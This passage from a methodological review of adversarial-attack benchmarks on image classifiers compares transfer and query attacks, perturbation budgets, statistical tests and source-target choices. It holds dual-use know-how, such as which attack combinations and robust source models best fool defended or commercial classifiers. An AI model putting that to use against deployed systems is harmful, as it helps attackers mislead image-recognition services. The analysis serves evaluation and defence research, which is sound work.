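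Zhao and colleagues call this weakness surprising because DiffPure's inventors had claimed better white-box robustness than adversarial training. A test with PGD or DI alone would have missed it. But the finding may depend heavily on the budget. At 8/255, CDA's success rate on the undefended DenseNet-121 falls from 99.2% to 45.4%, and RFA's falls from 77.7% to 22.7%. Zhao and colleagues give no DiffPure results at that budget. The weakness is well supported at 16/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS, which randomly perturbs both the image and the transformations applied to it, fools DiffPure on 88.9% of images.

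The AT column also supports the earlier inference that when success rates barely change between attacks, clean errors explain them. AT misclassifies 22.2% of clean images and 22.1% of images perturbed with PGD. FD, a second adversarially trained network, misclassifies 18.6% in both cases.

A reader can't interpret such a column without a reliable clean accuracy. For a network adversarially trained under L2, both versions of the work report a 61.2% success rate for PGD, but the clean accuracy is 43.2% in the first and 77.0% in the second. PGD adds about 4 points of error if the first clean accuracy is right and about 38 if the second is.

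### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Researchers give every attack the same ε partly so that no attack wins by making more visible changes. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this works by comparing the attacked images with the originals on five measures. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the average squared change is smaller. On the 0–255 scale, a PSNR of P corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 255 × 10^(−P/20) per pixel value. An attack that moved every value by the full 16 units would have a PSNR of 24.05.

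The third column below shows values converted with that formula. SSIM compares local image structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts, and a lower value means the images are more similar.

| Attack | PSNR | Typical change, out of 16 | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6% |
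| DI | 28.0 | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0% |
| MI | 24.9 | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7% |
| CDA | 24.2 | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2% |

CDA uses almost the whole budget on almost every value, while PGD uses less than two-thirds of it. MI's changes are nearly 50% larger than PGD's, so part of its 6-point advantage may come from changing the image more. DI beats PGD by 19 points with changes of practically the same size, so its result is more impressive than it looks from success rates alone. However, DI does worse than PGD on FID (66 against 34, where lower is better), which compares the whole collection of attacked images with the originals.

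SSIM and PSNR do not always agree. RFA has the best SSIM (0.751) of all 24 attacks, including PGD, but its PSNR is only 24.5. Its perturbation is large but smooth, so it leaves edges and textures mostly intact.

Zhao and colleagues also had ten graduate students compare the quality of attacked images. The students saw 3,000 pairs, made from 10 photographs and covering every combination of the 24 attacks, and judged which image in each pair had higher quality or whether the two were similar. They rated the generative attacks lowest and found images from the same attack family more alike than images from different families. The study is small, with only ten photographs for each comparison of two attacks, and the students already knew about adversarial examples. It tested relative quality, not whether people would notice an attack in ordinary use.

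Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to identify which attack produced an image, and it was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Using the same ε does not make attacks equally visible. Papers can report several measures of visibility, as Zhao and colleagues advise, or lower ε for the more visible attack until the two are equally visible, then compare their transfer rates.

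### TA-Bench: a stronger baseline

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks. Ten ImageNet models serve as both sources and targets, and 15 more serve only as targets. The attacks run for 100 steps within an L∞ budget of 8/255, on 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly before the attack. The score is the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

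Each target applies its usual resizing and cropping, which the attacker doesn't know. Many earlier papers skipped this step. For I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the source, skipping it lowers the targets' accuracy from 87.79% to 86.16%, so the attack looks slightly stronger than it would be in practice.

Li and colleagues then tested whether three newer methods succeeded because of their new ideas or because they used extra gradients. VT computes 20 gradients per step. IR discourages interactions between parts of the perturbation, and TAIG replaces the ordinary gradient with an average along a path of altered images. IR and TAIG also average over several randomly altered copies. For each method, they made a baseline with the same kind of random alteration and the same number of gradients, but without the new idea. Each baseline transferred better than its corresponding method. For VT, this fits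 Wang and colleagues' formula, in which the corrected gradient is just the average over nearby points.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues searched through combinations of existing augmentations and momentum methods, with only one altered copy per step to limit computation. The best combination adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, and uses DI, TI and PI. It reduces the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for plain I-FGSM. NAA, the best of the newer gradient methods when added to I-FGSM, reduces it only to 72.65%. Adding SI to the combination raises accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raises it to 44.11%. They suspect that too many alterations make the image unlike anything the network was trained on, but they used default settings throughout and didn't tune the combinations.

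The combination also beats the generative attacks. With ResNet-152 as the source, it lowers average accuracy to 31.14%, while GAPF, the best generative attack, lowers it only to 52.91%. Zhao and colleagues ranked the generative attacks first, but they used twice the budget and gave each competing attack only one technique.

Li and colleagues advise authors to test a new method on top of a strong combination as well as I-FGSM, use varied source and target models, and include a baseline with the same augmentation. In their own tests, they tuned each method's settings on 500 images that they kept out of the final evaluation.

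### Newer attacks below VMI-FGSM

Wang and colleagues also found older gradient attacks beating newer ones. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% over their 13 models, while the later AI-FGTM averages 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts both the momentum and the step size, averages 39.9%. The order is the same when the source model is excluded from the average. Wang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

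That conclusion needs a qualification, because VMI-FGSM uses far more gradients. AI-FGTM needs only one per step, and AdaMSI-FGM appears to need only one as well. A fairer rival for both is MI-FGSM, which also uses one and averages 38.3%. AdaMSI-FGM is then slightly better than the older attack and AI-FGTM slightly worse. The benchmark shows that an attacker who can afford the extra gradients should choose VMI-FGSM. It doesn't show that the ideas behind the later two attacks are worthless at equal cost. (Comparison at equal running time comes up again with query attacks.)

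For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that authors report how much computation their attacks use. They also advise comparing each attack with others in its family, and testing separately how well attacks from different families work together.

Two further recommendations concern the test itself. The first is to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. Attacks work with fractional pixel values, but ordinary files store whole numbers, so a change of 6.4 units becomes 6. JPEG files also discard fine detail, which can remove part of the perturbation. An attack that succeeds only before saving is of little use to someone who has to upload a picture.

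The second is to use current pretrained weights. The torchvision library, a common source of pretrained networks, has updated its ResNet weights. The new ones were trained on more heavily altered images and resist attacks better, so an attack tested on the old weights can look stronger than it is on a current model. Since the library's defaults can change again, a paper should also name the weights it used.

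### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a perfectly matched comparison uses a limited number of images. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval around the measured rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 50% on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way. It is 1.4 points on 5,000 images and nearly 10 on 100.

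Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with 100 images per attack because of cost. PGD changed the service's top label on 55% of them, DI on 65% and GAPF on 94%. GAPF's lead is clear, but DI's 10-point lead over PGD could be chance, since the 95% margin of error for the difference between two separate samples of that size is more than 13 points.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated their main experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results each time, and the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. These repeats measure the randomness inside an attack, but they give little information about how the rate would change with different images, which the interval above estimates. Even so, they go further than the 23 original papers, in which Zhao and colleagues found no statistical analysis.

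When two attacks run on the same images, treating them as separate samples wastes information. Some photographs are easy to attack and both methods succeed on them, while others defeat both. Only the images on which the results differ help to decide which attack is better. McNemar's test uses just those images. If b is the number that only attack A fools and c the number that only attack B fools, the test statistic is

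(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose A succeeds on 520 of 1,000 images and B on 500. Those totals could come from either of these invented experiments:

| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 490 | 30 | 10 | 470 | 20²/40 = 10.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 300 | 220 | 200 | 280 | 20²/420 = 0.95 |

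If the attacks were equally good, each image on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 220 to 200 about a third of the time. An unpaired calculation gives the same result in both cases, a difference of 2 points, plus or minus 4.4. Published tables contain only the totals, so readers can't run the paired test unless the authors release the result for each image.

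Averaging over many targets still leaves sampling error. Thirteen models tested on the same 1,000 photographs do not provide 13,000 independent trials, because an image that is easy to attack on one model is often easy to attack on others. The 0.1-point gap between AdaMSI-FGM and NI-FGSM in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the 16-point gap between AI-FGTM and VMI-FGSM is far too large to be sampling error.

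Statistical significance also doesn't make a comparison fair. In the opening comparison, VT led by 3 points using 20 copies against one. If the comparison used all 5,000 images, that lead is larger than its unpaired interval of about 1.8 points. The lead was real, but it most likely came from the extra copies.

### When a gain on top of an old method is real

Comparing A+B with B can be fair when A and B come from different families. DI changes the image and SGM changes how gradients flow through the source model, so an attacker can use both, and comparing SGM+DI with DI shows whether SGM still helps once DI is in place. Zhao and colleagues added DI or MI to attacks from other families and found that the ranking within each family stayed largely the same, which suggests that a good method usually remains good in combination.

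Li and colleagues' results are less encouraging. These are the targets' average accuracies (%) when each method runs on plain I-FGSM and on the strong combination, with ResNet-50 as the source architecture. Lower accuracy is again better for the attacker.

| Added method | On I-FGSM | On the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79 | 35.70 |
| NAA | 70.34 | 38.04 |
| FIA | 68.48 | 38.22 |
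| SGM | 72.56 | 31.97 |
| RFA | 47.49 | 43.00 |
| LGV | 74.84 | 31.82 |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40 | 27.09 |

Every method improves I-FGSM by at least 12 points, so any of them would look successful from the first column alone. On the strong combination, NAA, FIA and RFA make the attack worse. RFA has by far the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. SGM, LGV and MoreBayesian still help, by roughly 4, 4 and 9 points. LGV and MoreBayesian both retrain the source model to obtain a set of slightly different models, and that variety evidently helps in a way that altering the image does not.

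The two studies can both be right. Zhao and colleagues added one technique at a time and ranked the attacks within a family, while Li and colleagues added five and tested whether any gain remained. A gain over one older method can disappear when other older methods already provide the same benefit.

To show that a new method A improves on an old method B, an experimenter would first run B alone, B with as many gradients as A+B uses, and A+B. If A+B beats B alone but not B with the extra gradients, the extra computation explains the gain. The experimenter would then run the strongest known combination with and without A, again with equal numbers of gradients. Each version needs its own tuning on images outside the test set, and all versions should be run on the same test images so that a paired test can show whether the remaining gain is larger than chance would produce.

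## Changing the source and target models reverses conclusions

LGV was one of the few methods that still helped when Li and colleagues added it to a strong combination of older ones. Djilani and colleagues found that it changes a standard ResNet-50's prediction on 87.39% of images, but its success rate on a defended network from 2020 is 2.17%. They took their defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack.

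They tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Nine are transfer attacks that use a standard network as their source. The other four query the target, and two of these, BASES and TREMBA, also use source models. BASES crafts examples on ten sources and adjusts each source's weight according to the target's outputs. TREMBA trains a generator on its sources, then queries the target to search the perturbations the generator can produce.

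The fall from 87.39% to 2.17% reflects a change of architecture as well as a defence, because the defended network is a ResNet-18. A cleaner comparison uses two copies of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Defended, 4/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Defended, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77 | 1.53 | 88.79 | 10.52 |
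| LGV | 90.11 | 1.33 | 99.66 | 15.16 |
| BASES | 81.08 | 2.83 | 99.56 | 13.76 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 3.56 | 99.84 | 32.67 |

LGV's 32-point lead over MI-FGSM disappears on the defended network at the smaller budget. (Elsewhere the paper gives 2.92% for LGV on that network at 4/255, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Djilani and colleagues count only changed predictions, so errors on clean inputs can't explain any of these rates.

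BASES and TREMBA barely improve with four times their usual computation, reaching success rates of 2.56% and 5.24% on the defended network at 4/255. Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no source model, does better, succeeding on 16.06% of images on that network, compared with 79.04% on the standard network.

### What AutoAttack's success rate predicts

Djilani and colleagues then ran the attacks on nine defended models and compared the results with the success rate of AutoAttack, which has full access to each target. The transfer attacks and BASES again used standard source models.

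| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
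| Ensemble (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | 25.48 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 |

On the four Swin and ConvNeXt models that stand alone, AutoAttack succeeds on about 26 to 28% of images, Square on just under 9%, and the transfer attacks on about 1% or less. These models have many adversarial examples within the budget, but transfer attacks from standard source models rarely find them.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that resistance to AutoAttack can serve as a proxy for resistance to black-box attacks. The table supports this for large differences, since the ResNets at the top are weaker in every column than the four strong single models, but not for smaller ones. Going from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50-2 lowers AutoAttack's success rate by nearly 8 points but slightly raises LGV's. Among the strongest models, MI-FGSM's success rates of 0.49% and 0.56% are about 25 and 28 images out of 5,000, a difference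 that chance could easily produce.

The nine models also provide fewer than nine independent cases, because three share one training recipe and four share another. The rank correlation between the AutoAttack and LGV columns is 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without the ensemble, the correlation is 0.71.

The ensemble combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one. It has the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine models, but it is the easiest target for seven of the black-box attacks, including MI-FGSM and BASES. According to Djilani and colleagues, this is probably because the attacks' standard source models resemble its standard network.

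This is consistent with the finding that source success rates are weak evidence about transfer, because AutoAttack's rate here is measured on the target. An attacker with full access could have found any adversarial example that a black-box attacker finds within the budget, so the target's true white-box vulnerability is an upper limit on every black-box success rate. AutoAttack's measured rate is a lower bound on that limit. A source success rate is measured on a different model, so it doesn't limit black-box success on the target.

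The AutoAttack ceiling doesn't determine how close a particular attack will come to it. The ensemble and Swin-L have practically the same AutoAttack success rate, but BASES succeeds nearly four times as often on the ensemble as on Swin-L.

### Adversarially trained sources

If attacks fail on defended targets because their source models are standard networks, they should succeed more often with defended sources. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing a standard WideResNet-101-2 source with an adversarially trained one, and they added a defended Swin-B for the attacks that use several sources. Each cell below gives the success rate with standard sources and then with defended ones.

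| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Swin-L | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 → 15.96 | 0.51 → 8.94 | 2.00 → 7.59 |
| DI-FGSM | 65.95 → 15.28 | 0.88 → 8.72 | 2.79 → 7.07 |
| LGV | 87.39 → 81.34 | 1.10 → 1.57 | 2.57 → 4.90 |
| BASES | 81.08 → 17.94 | 1.26 → 12.55 | 4.77 → 11.77 |

Across 11 attacks and four defended target models, robust source models raise the average success rate by 6.49 points (the paper also gives 6.42), from about 1.5% to 7.9%. Against the standard ResNet-50, they lower the success rate by 35.19 points.

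Switching from standard to robust sources also reverses the ensemble's position. It is easier to fool than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L for all 11 attacks with standard sources, but the hardest of the three to fool for eight of them with robust sources. This is good evidence that the ensemble's weakness comes from its standard half. It also means that the ensemble is weak against black-box attacks only when the attacker uses standard sources.

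LGV gains so little because its retraining, which uses a high learning rate, removes the source's defence. When Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of the retrained models, all had 0% robust accuracy. Models made by GHOST, which randomly varies the source's skip connections without retraining, averaged 51.54%. LGV has the highest success rate of any transfer attack on the standard ResNet-50, but with robust sources it comes second to last on Swin-L.

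BASES's increase to 12.55% is the largest on Swin-L, but part of it may come from adding Swin-B as a source, because Swin-B is a smaller network of the same type as the target and was trained with the same recipe. BASES also queries the target, so 12.55% isn't a pure transfer rate.

Djilani and colleagues compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images to see why the match between source and target matters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Defended targets had gradients closer to those of defended sources, even across very different architectures. Closer gradients make an attack less likely to push the target the wrong way, as happened with the two linear classifiers.

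Attackers can easily obtain defended models to use as sources, because leaderboards distribute them publicly. Djilani and colleagues examined the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of the designers had considered whether their new model might help an attacker.

### The opposite result on standard targets

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that attacks made on robust source models transfer better to both defended and standard targets. They used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack, MIG, adds momentum to gradients averaged over 20 versions of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and, like Li and colleagues, measured the targets' accuracy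 on the attacked images.

The clean accuracies and the last two columns below are calculated from their results for individual models.

| Source | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 25% |
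| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that attacks transferred from robust source models leave robust target models with only 13.2% accuracy, about half of what they leave standard targets. But the robust targets were already 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, and these attacks lower the accuracy of both groups by about 51 points. Whether robust targets are affected more therefore depends on whether one compares the points lost, which are about equal, or the share of clean accuracy lost, which is larger for robust targets.

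In both experiments, standard sources do badly against defended targets and robust sources do much better. The results differ for standard targets, where robust sources lose 35 points in one experiment and gain about 6 in the other.

The perturbation budget is one plausible cause. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, RFA, which also uses a robust source, lost most of its success against an undefended network when the budget fell from 16/255 to 8/255. Robust sources may produce perturbations that transfer widely when large but hardly work when small, and Djilani and colleagues used an even smaller budget of 4/255.

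The source models also differ in robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255, using a form of adversarial training that saves computation by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation. Their defended DenseNet-121 has 63.5% accuracy on clean images, 33.3% under white-box PGD at 2/255, and 8.1% at 5/255. Djilani and colleagues describe their own models as extremely robust and distinguish them from the mildly robust sources in some earlier work. Neither group ran the same sources at both budgets, so the two causes can't be separated from their results.

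The low accuracy of the robust targets calls for the same caution, because the attack's budget is eight times the one they were trained for. White-box PGD at 5/255 already reduces these eight targets to about 10% accuracy on average. Their 13.2% accuracy under transfer attacks at 16/255 shows that sources can share weaknesses with targets, but not that the defence fails within the budget it was trained for.

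Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make all models easier to attack, because each newly defended model is a better source model. They suggest that robust networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. For example, a defended DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version responds more to feather texture and background. The explanation is reasonable, but a few heat maps are weak evidence for it. At 4/255, the results of Djilani and colleagues support a narrower warning, that publishing strong defended models helps attackers fool other defended models.

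### How to report a source-by-target table

*Defense That Attacks* reports results for each of the 128 source-target pairs behind its four averages. These results show that architecture can matter as much as training. Attacks made on a standard EfficientNet-B0 reduce the standard targets to 22.8% accuracy on average, so it is a stronger source than three of the four robust networks. When the source and target belong to the same family, the standard source is sometimes stronger than the robust one. A standard DenseNet-121 reduces a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while the robust version reduces it to 11.95%.

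In a full table, each row is a source and each column a target. The diagonal, where source and target are the same model, contains white-box results. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink*, mark those cells and exclude them from their averages. Their attack stretches and shrinks parts of the image before each gradient calculation, and a later version, FRO, also tilts the image in perspective. They compare FRO with five other attacks using five sources and 11 targets, at 16/255 and with 21 altered copies per step for every attack.

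Removing the diagonal creates a smaller problem, because each source then faces a different set of targets. FRO's lowest transfer rate is 80.4% with ViT as the source and 70.1% with DenseNet-121. This gap doesn't show that ViT is the safer choice for an attacker, because the 70.1% is the rate on ViT itself, a hard target that ViT's row leaves out. The table below includes only the seven targets that never serve as sources. Its averages are calculated from the individual rates, in per cent.

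| Source for FRO | 3 convolutional targets | 4 transformer targets | All 7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 83.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 (PiT) |
| Inception-v3 | 90.9 | 77.5 | 83.2 | 71.4 (PiT) |
| ViT | 82.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.4 (ResNet-50) |
| ResNet-101 | 91.8 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 80.7 (CaiT) |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.1 | 79.8 (PiT) |

On these shared targets, ViT's lowest success rate is less than one percentage point above DenseNet-121's. ViT is the worst source for convolutional targets and the best for transformer targets, so the overall mean depends on how many of each the experimenter included. The gap between a source's mean and its lowest success rate ranges from about 5 points for ViT to 12 for ResNet-18.

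Changing the source model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With Inception-v3 as the source, SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, has an average success rate of 77.7% on the seven targets, compared with 67.0% for OPS. With ResNet-101 as the source, OPS leads by 85.7% to 79.2%. A paper that used only one of these sources would therefore rank the two attacks incorrectly for the other.

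Target models need to be grouped by training as well as by architecture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) attack 13 targets at 8/255 and group them into transformers, standard convolutional networks and defended convolutional networks. With the transformer Visformer as the source, GNS-HFA, one of the attacks they test, has an average success rate of 59.0% on the other five transformers, 67.3% on the standard convolutional networks and 43.3% on the defended ones. Visformer's design includes convolutions, which may be why its examples transfer so well to standard convolutional networks.

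A report based on such a table would give each target's clean error and, for every group of targets, the mean, range and lowest transfer rate. The lowest rate is what an attacker can expect from an unlucky choice of source. Someone defending a model needs the highest rate in that model's column.

### Choosing the best source after the fact

Liu and colleagues also report, for each target, the highest success rate that any attack achieved from any other source model. They say this measure reflects a practical situation in which an attacker can choose among several source models. FRO achieves the highest rate on six of the 11 targets.

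An attacker can own several source models, but choosing the best one for each target requires knowing how they all perform on that target, which an attacker who can't query it doesn't know. With FRO, the best source is DenseNet-121 for ResNet-50, ResNet-18 for Swin, and ViT for CaiT. The attacker couldn't identify these from the success rates on the source models, which are all close to 100%.

Picking the best source for each of the seven shared targets gives FRO an average of 92.5%. Using DenseNet-121 for all of them gives 90.1%, but an attacker would also need to have seen the table to choose it. An attacker choosing a source at random could expect 87.1%, the average over all five sources.

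Choosing the source model in hindsight helps much more when some targets are defended. In an experiment by Djilani and colleagues, MI-FGSM succeeds 51.62% of the time against the standard ResNet-50 with the right kind of source and 15.96% with the wrong kind. Against Swin-L, the rates are 8.94% and 0.51%. Djilani and colleagues advise attackers to choose a source according to how robust the target seems, which requires a way to estimate the target's robustness.

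An attacker sometimes knows which model the target uses, for example because a company has published it. An attacker with query access can also test source models on the target, as BASES does when it adjusts the weight it gives each one, but those queries should then be counted as part of the attack. If the attacker has neither this knowledge nor query access, a fair experiment would choose the source model on one set of targets and report its success on another.

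The highest success rate is still the right one for judging a defence, because the defender can't control which source models an attacker uses. For BASES against Swin-L, the highest rate is 12.55%, obtained with robust sources, which is ten times the rate with standard sources alone.

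## Black-box attacks with unequal access to the target

When attackers have source models and can also query the target, a comparison is unfair if only one of the attacks uses both. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, compared ODS-RGF, which uses both, with Square Attack, which uses only queries. ODS-RGF needed little more than half as many queries as Square Attack. Suya and colleagues then tested a simple attack with the same access as ODS-RGF, and it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

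### The hybrid baseline

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, starts by covering the image with vertical stripes that use the full perturbation budget. It then tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the target closer to an error. ODS-RGF builds on RGF, which estimates the gradient from the target's scores as it moves the image in random directions. ODS replaces these random directions with gradients from source models, chosen to change the outputs in as many different ways as possible.

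Suya and colleagues added Hybrid-Square, an attack that crafts an adversarial example on four source models and sends it to the target. If the example fails, Square Attack runs on that image.

| Attack | Source models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Not used | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Used | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Used | 100% | 117 |

The attacks in the top two rows, ODS-RGF and Square Attack, differ in access as well as in search method, so either difference could explain why ODS-RGF needs fewer queries. With the same access as Hybrid-Square, ODS-RGF uses more than ten times as many queries and still fails on 2.3% of images. The original figures may be correct, but they don't support the claim that ODS-RGF is the best attack for someone with both resources. Tashiro and colleagues also claim that ODS halves the number of queries that leading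 black-box attacks need. That could still be true when the same attack is run with and without ODS, a comparison that the Hybrid-Square result doesn't provide.

The saving seems to come mostly from images whose transferred example worked without any search. If each of these images takes one query and every other image takes Square Attack's usual 2,317, then an average of 117 means that about 95% of the images needed no search, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2,317 ≈ 117. The remaining images are probably harder than average and need more queries, in which case the share that transferred was even higher.

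Poor source models also do little harm to Hybrid-Square, because a failed transfer uses one query and Square Attack then runs as usual. Hybrid-Square should do about as well as Square Attack on the defended ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested, where Square Attack did much better than BASES and TREMBA. Some of the researchers behind the re-evaluation had published the basic idea of Hybrid-Square before ODS-RGF appeared, so it was already available to Tashiro and colleagues.

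### Four dimensions of access

To make such mismatches easier to spot, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by four kinds of access:

- **Queries:** whether the attacker can send trial inputs to the target before the final one.
- **Detail of the answers:** whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them.
- **Quality of the data:** whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data that the target learned from. Both the images and the labels matter.
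- **Quantity of the data:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. There is no fixed threshold, because what counts as useful depends on the task.

Pretrained models complicate the last two. Someone who downloads a network may have no data at all but still benefits from the data that its developers used. Suya and colleagues therefore count the quantity as insufficient and judge quality by the downloaded model's training data. Three attacks then fit into the scheme as follows:

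| | DI | Square Attack | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detail of the answers | None | All scores | All scores |
| Quality of the data | Complete overlap | No overlap | Complete overlap |
| Quantity of the data | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Pretrained source model | Yes | No | Yes |

Square Attack needs no data, so labeling it "no overlap" is only a convention. It has the same query access as ODS-RGF but lacks the pretrained models and the well-matched data they were trained on.

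An attacker can always ignore information, so an attack that needs less access is a valid baseline for one that needs more. Commercial services often return scores for only the top few labels, but Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that setting, a version of NES. They adapted Square Attack to the same setting, with a chosen target label, only the top label's score and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted attack starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original while keeping that class on top. It clearly beat NES, but for most of the range it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label, so neither top-score attack gained much from the extra information.

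### Comparing figures from different papers

Earlier surveys had to rely largely on the success rates that each attack's inventors reported. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) collected results for 20 attacks and warned against comparing them directly. By their description, researchers count an attack as successful if it makes the target give a wrong label, stays within a query limit, and keeps the change to the image within a distance limit.

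Their example involves two attacks on Inception-v3. Square Attack has a reported success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM, an attack that also uses the target's scores, has 100%. Square Attack had to stay within an L2 distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM's rate has no distance limit. Without one, a successful "adversarial example" could be a picture of something else. (Their own compiled table gives ZO-ADMM 98%, a reminder that copying figures between papers can also introduce errors.)

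The three conditions reveal this mismatch but not others. P-RGF, another score-based attack, matches Square Attack on all three and has a 98.1% success rate on Inception-v3, but its L2 limit is about 16.4, more than three times Square Attack's. The conditions also leave out source models. Mahmood and Rathbun compare Square Attack's average of 73 queries with TREMBA's 27 and mention that the targets were different ResNets, but not that TREMBA also uses source models, the same kind of advantage that ODS-RGF had.

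### Success as a function of the query limit

Even when two attacks have equal access to the target, ranking them by success rate and average query count can give the wrong order. Suppose attack A breaks 50 of 100 images with 100 queries each. Attack B breaks the same 50 with 100 queries each, and 40 more with 1,000 queries each.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken within 100 queries | 50 | 50 |
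| Images broken within 1,000 queries | 50 | 90 |
| Average queries, successful images only | 100 | 500 |
| Median queries, successful images only | 100 | 100 |

B's average is (50 × 100 + 40 × 1,000) / 90 = 500 queries, five times A's, although B does at least as well as A at every query limit. B's average is higher because it includes the difficult images B breaks, while A's average excludes the images A fails to break. The median is the same for both attacks, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

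The average can include failures if each is counted as having used the full query limit, but the average then depends on that limit. At a limit of 1,000, both attacks average 550 queries over all 100 images. If the limit is 10,000 and neither attack breaks any more images, A averages 5,050 and B averages 1,450.

A better report gives the whole success curve:

S(q) = images broken with at most q queries / all images attacked

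B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good at every query limit. When two curves cross, the better attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, SimBA-DCT, a variant of the random-search attack SimBA, improves faster than SimBA at first but ends with a lower success rate. In the experiments in *Square Attack* (2019), SimBA's success rate levels off while Square Attack's keeps rising.

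The start of the curve also shows how often an attack succeeds before it can use any feedback. In a test by Suya and colleagues on Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query. Those successes lower its average query count but are little evidence of how well it searches.

Attacks that receive only the label need a distance limit as well, because they usually start with a wrong label and use their queries to make the change smaller. *CGBA* (2023) therefore counts a success only if the change is below a set size within a given number of queries. It also reports how the median size of the change falls as queries increase. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) uses five query limits, from 100 to 1,000. Fixing such limits before the experiment prevents researchers from choosing one at which their attack beats the others.

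### Common settings in BlackboxBench

Shared benchmarks remove many of the mismatches that *Back in Black* described. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one codebase. On ImageNet, it tested every query attack on the same 1,000 images, one per class, and against the same eight target models, three of them adversarially trained. When Zheng and colleagues repeated tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, the average results barely changed, although some images were much harder to attack than others.

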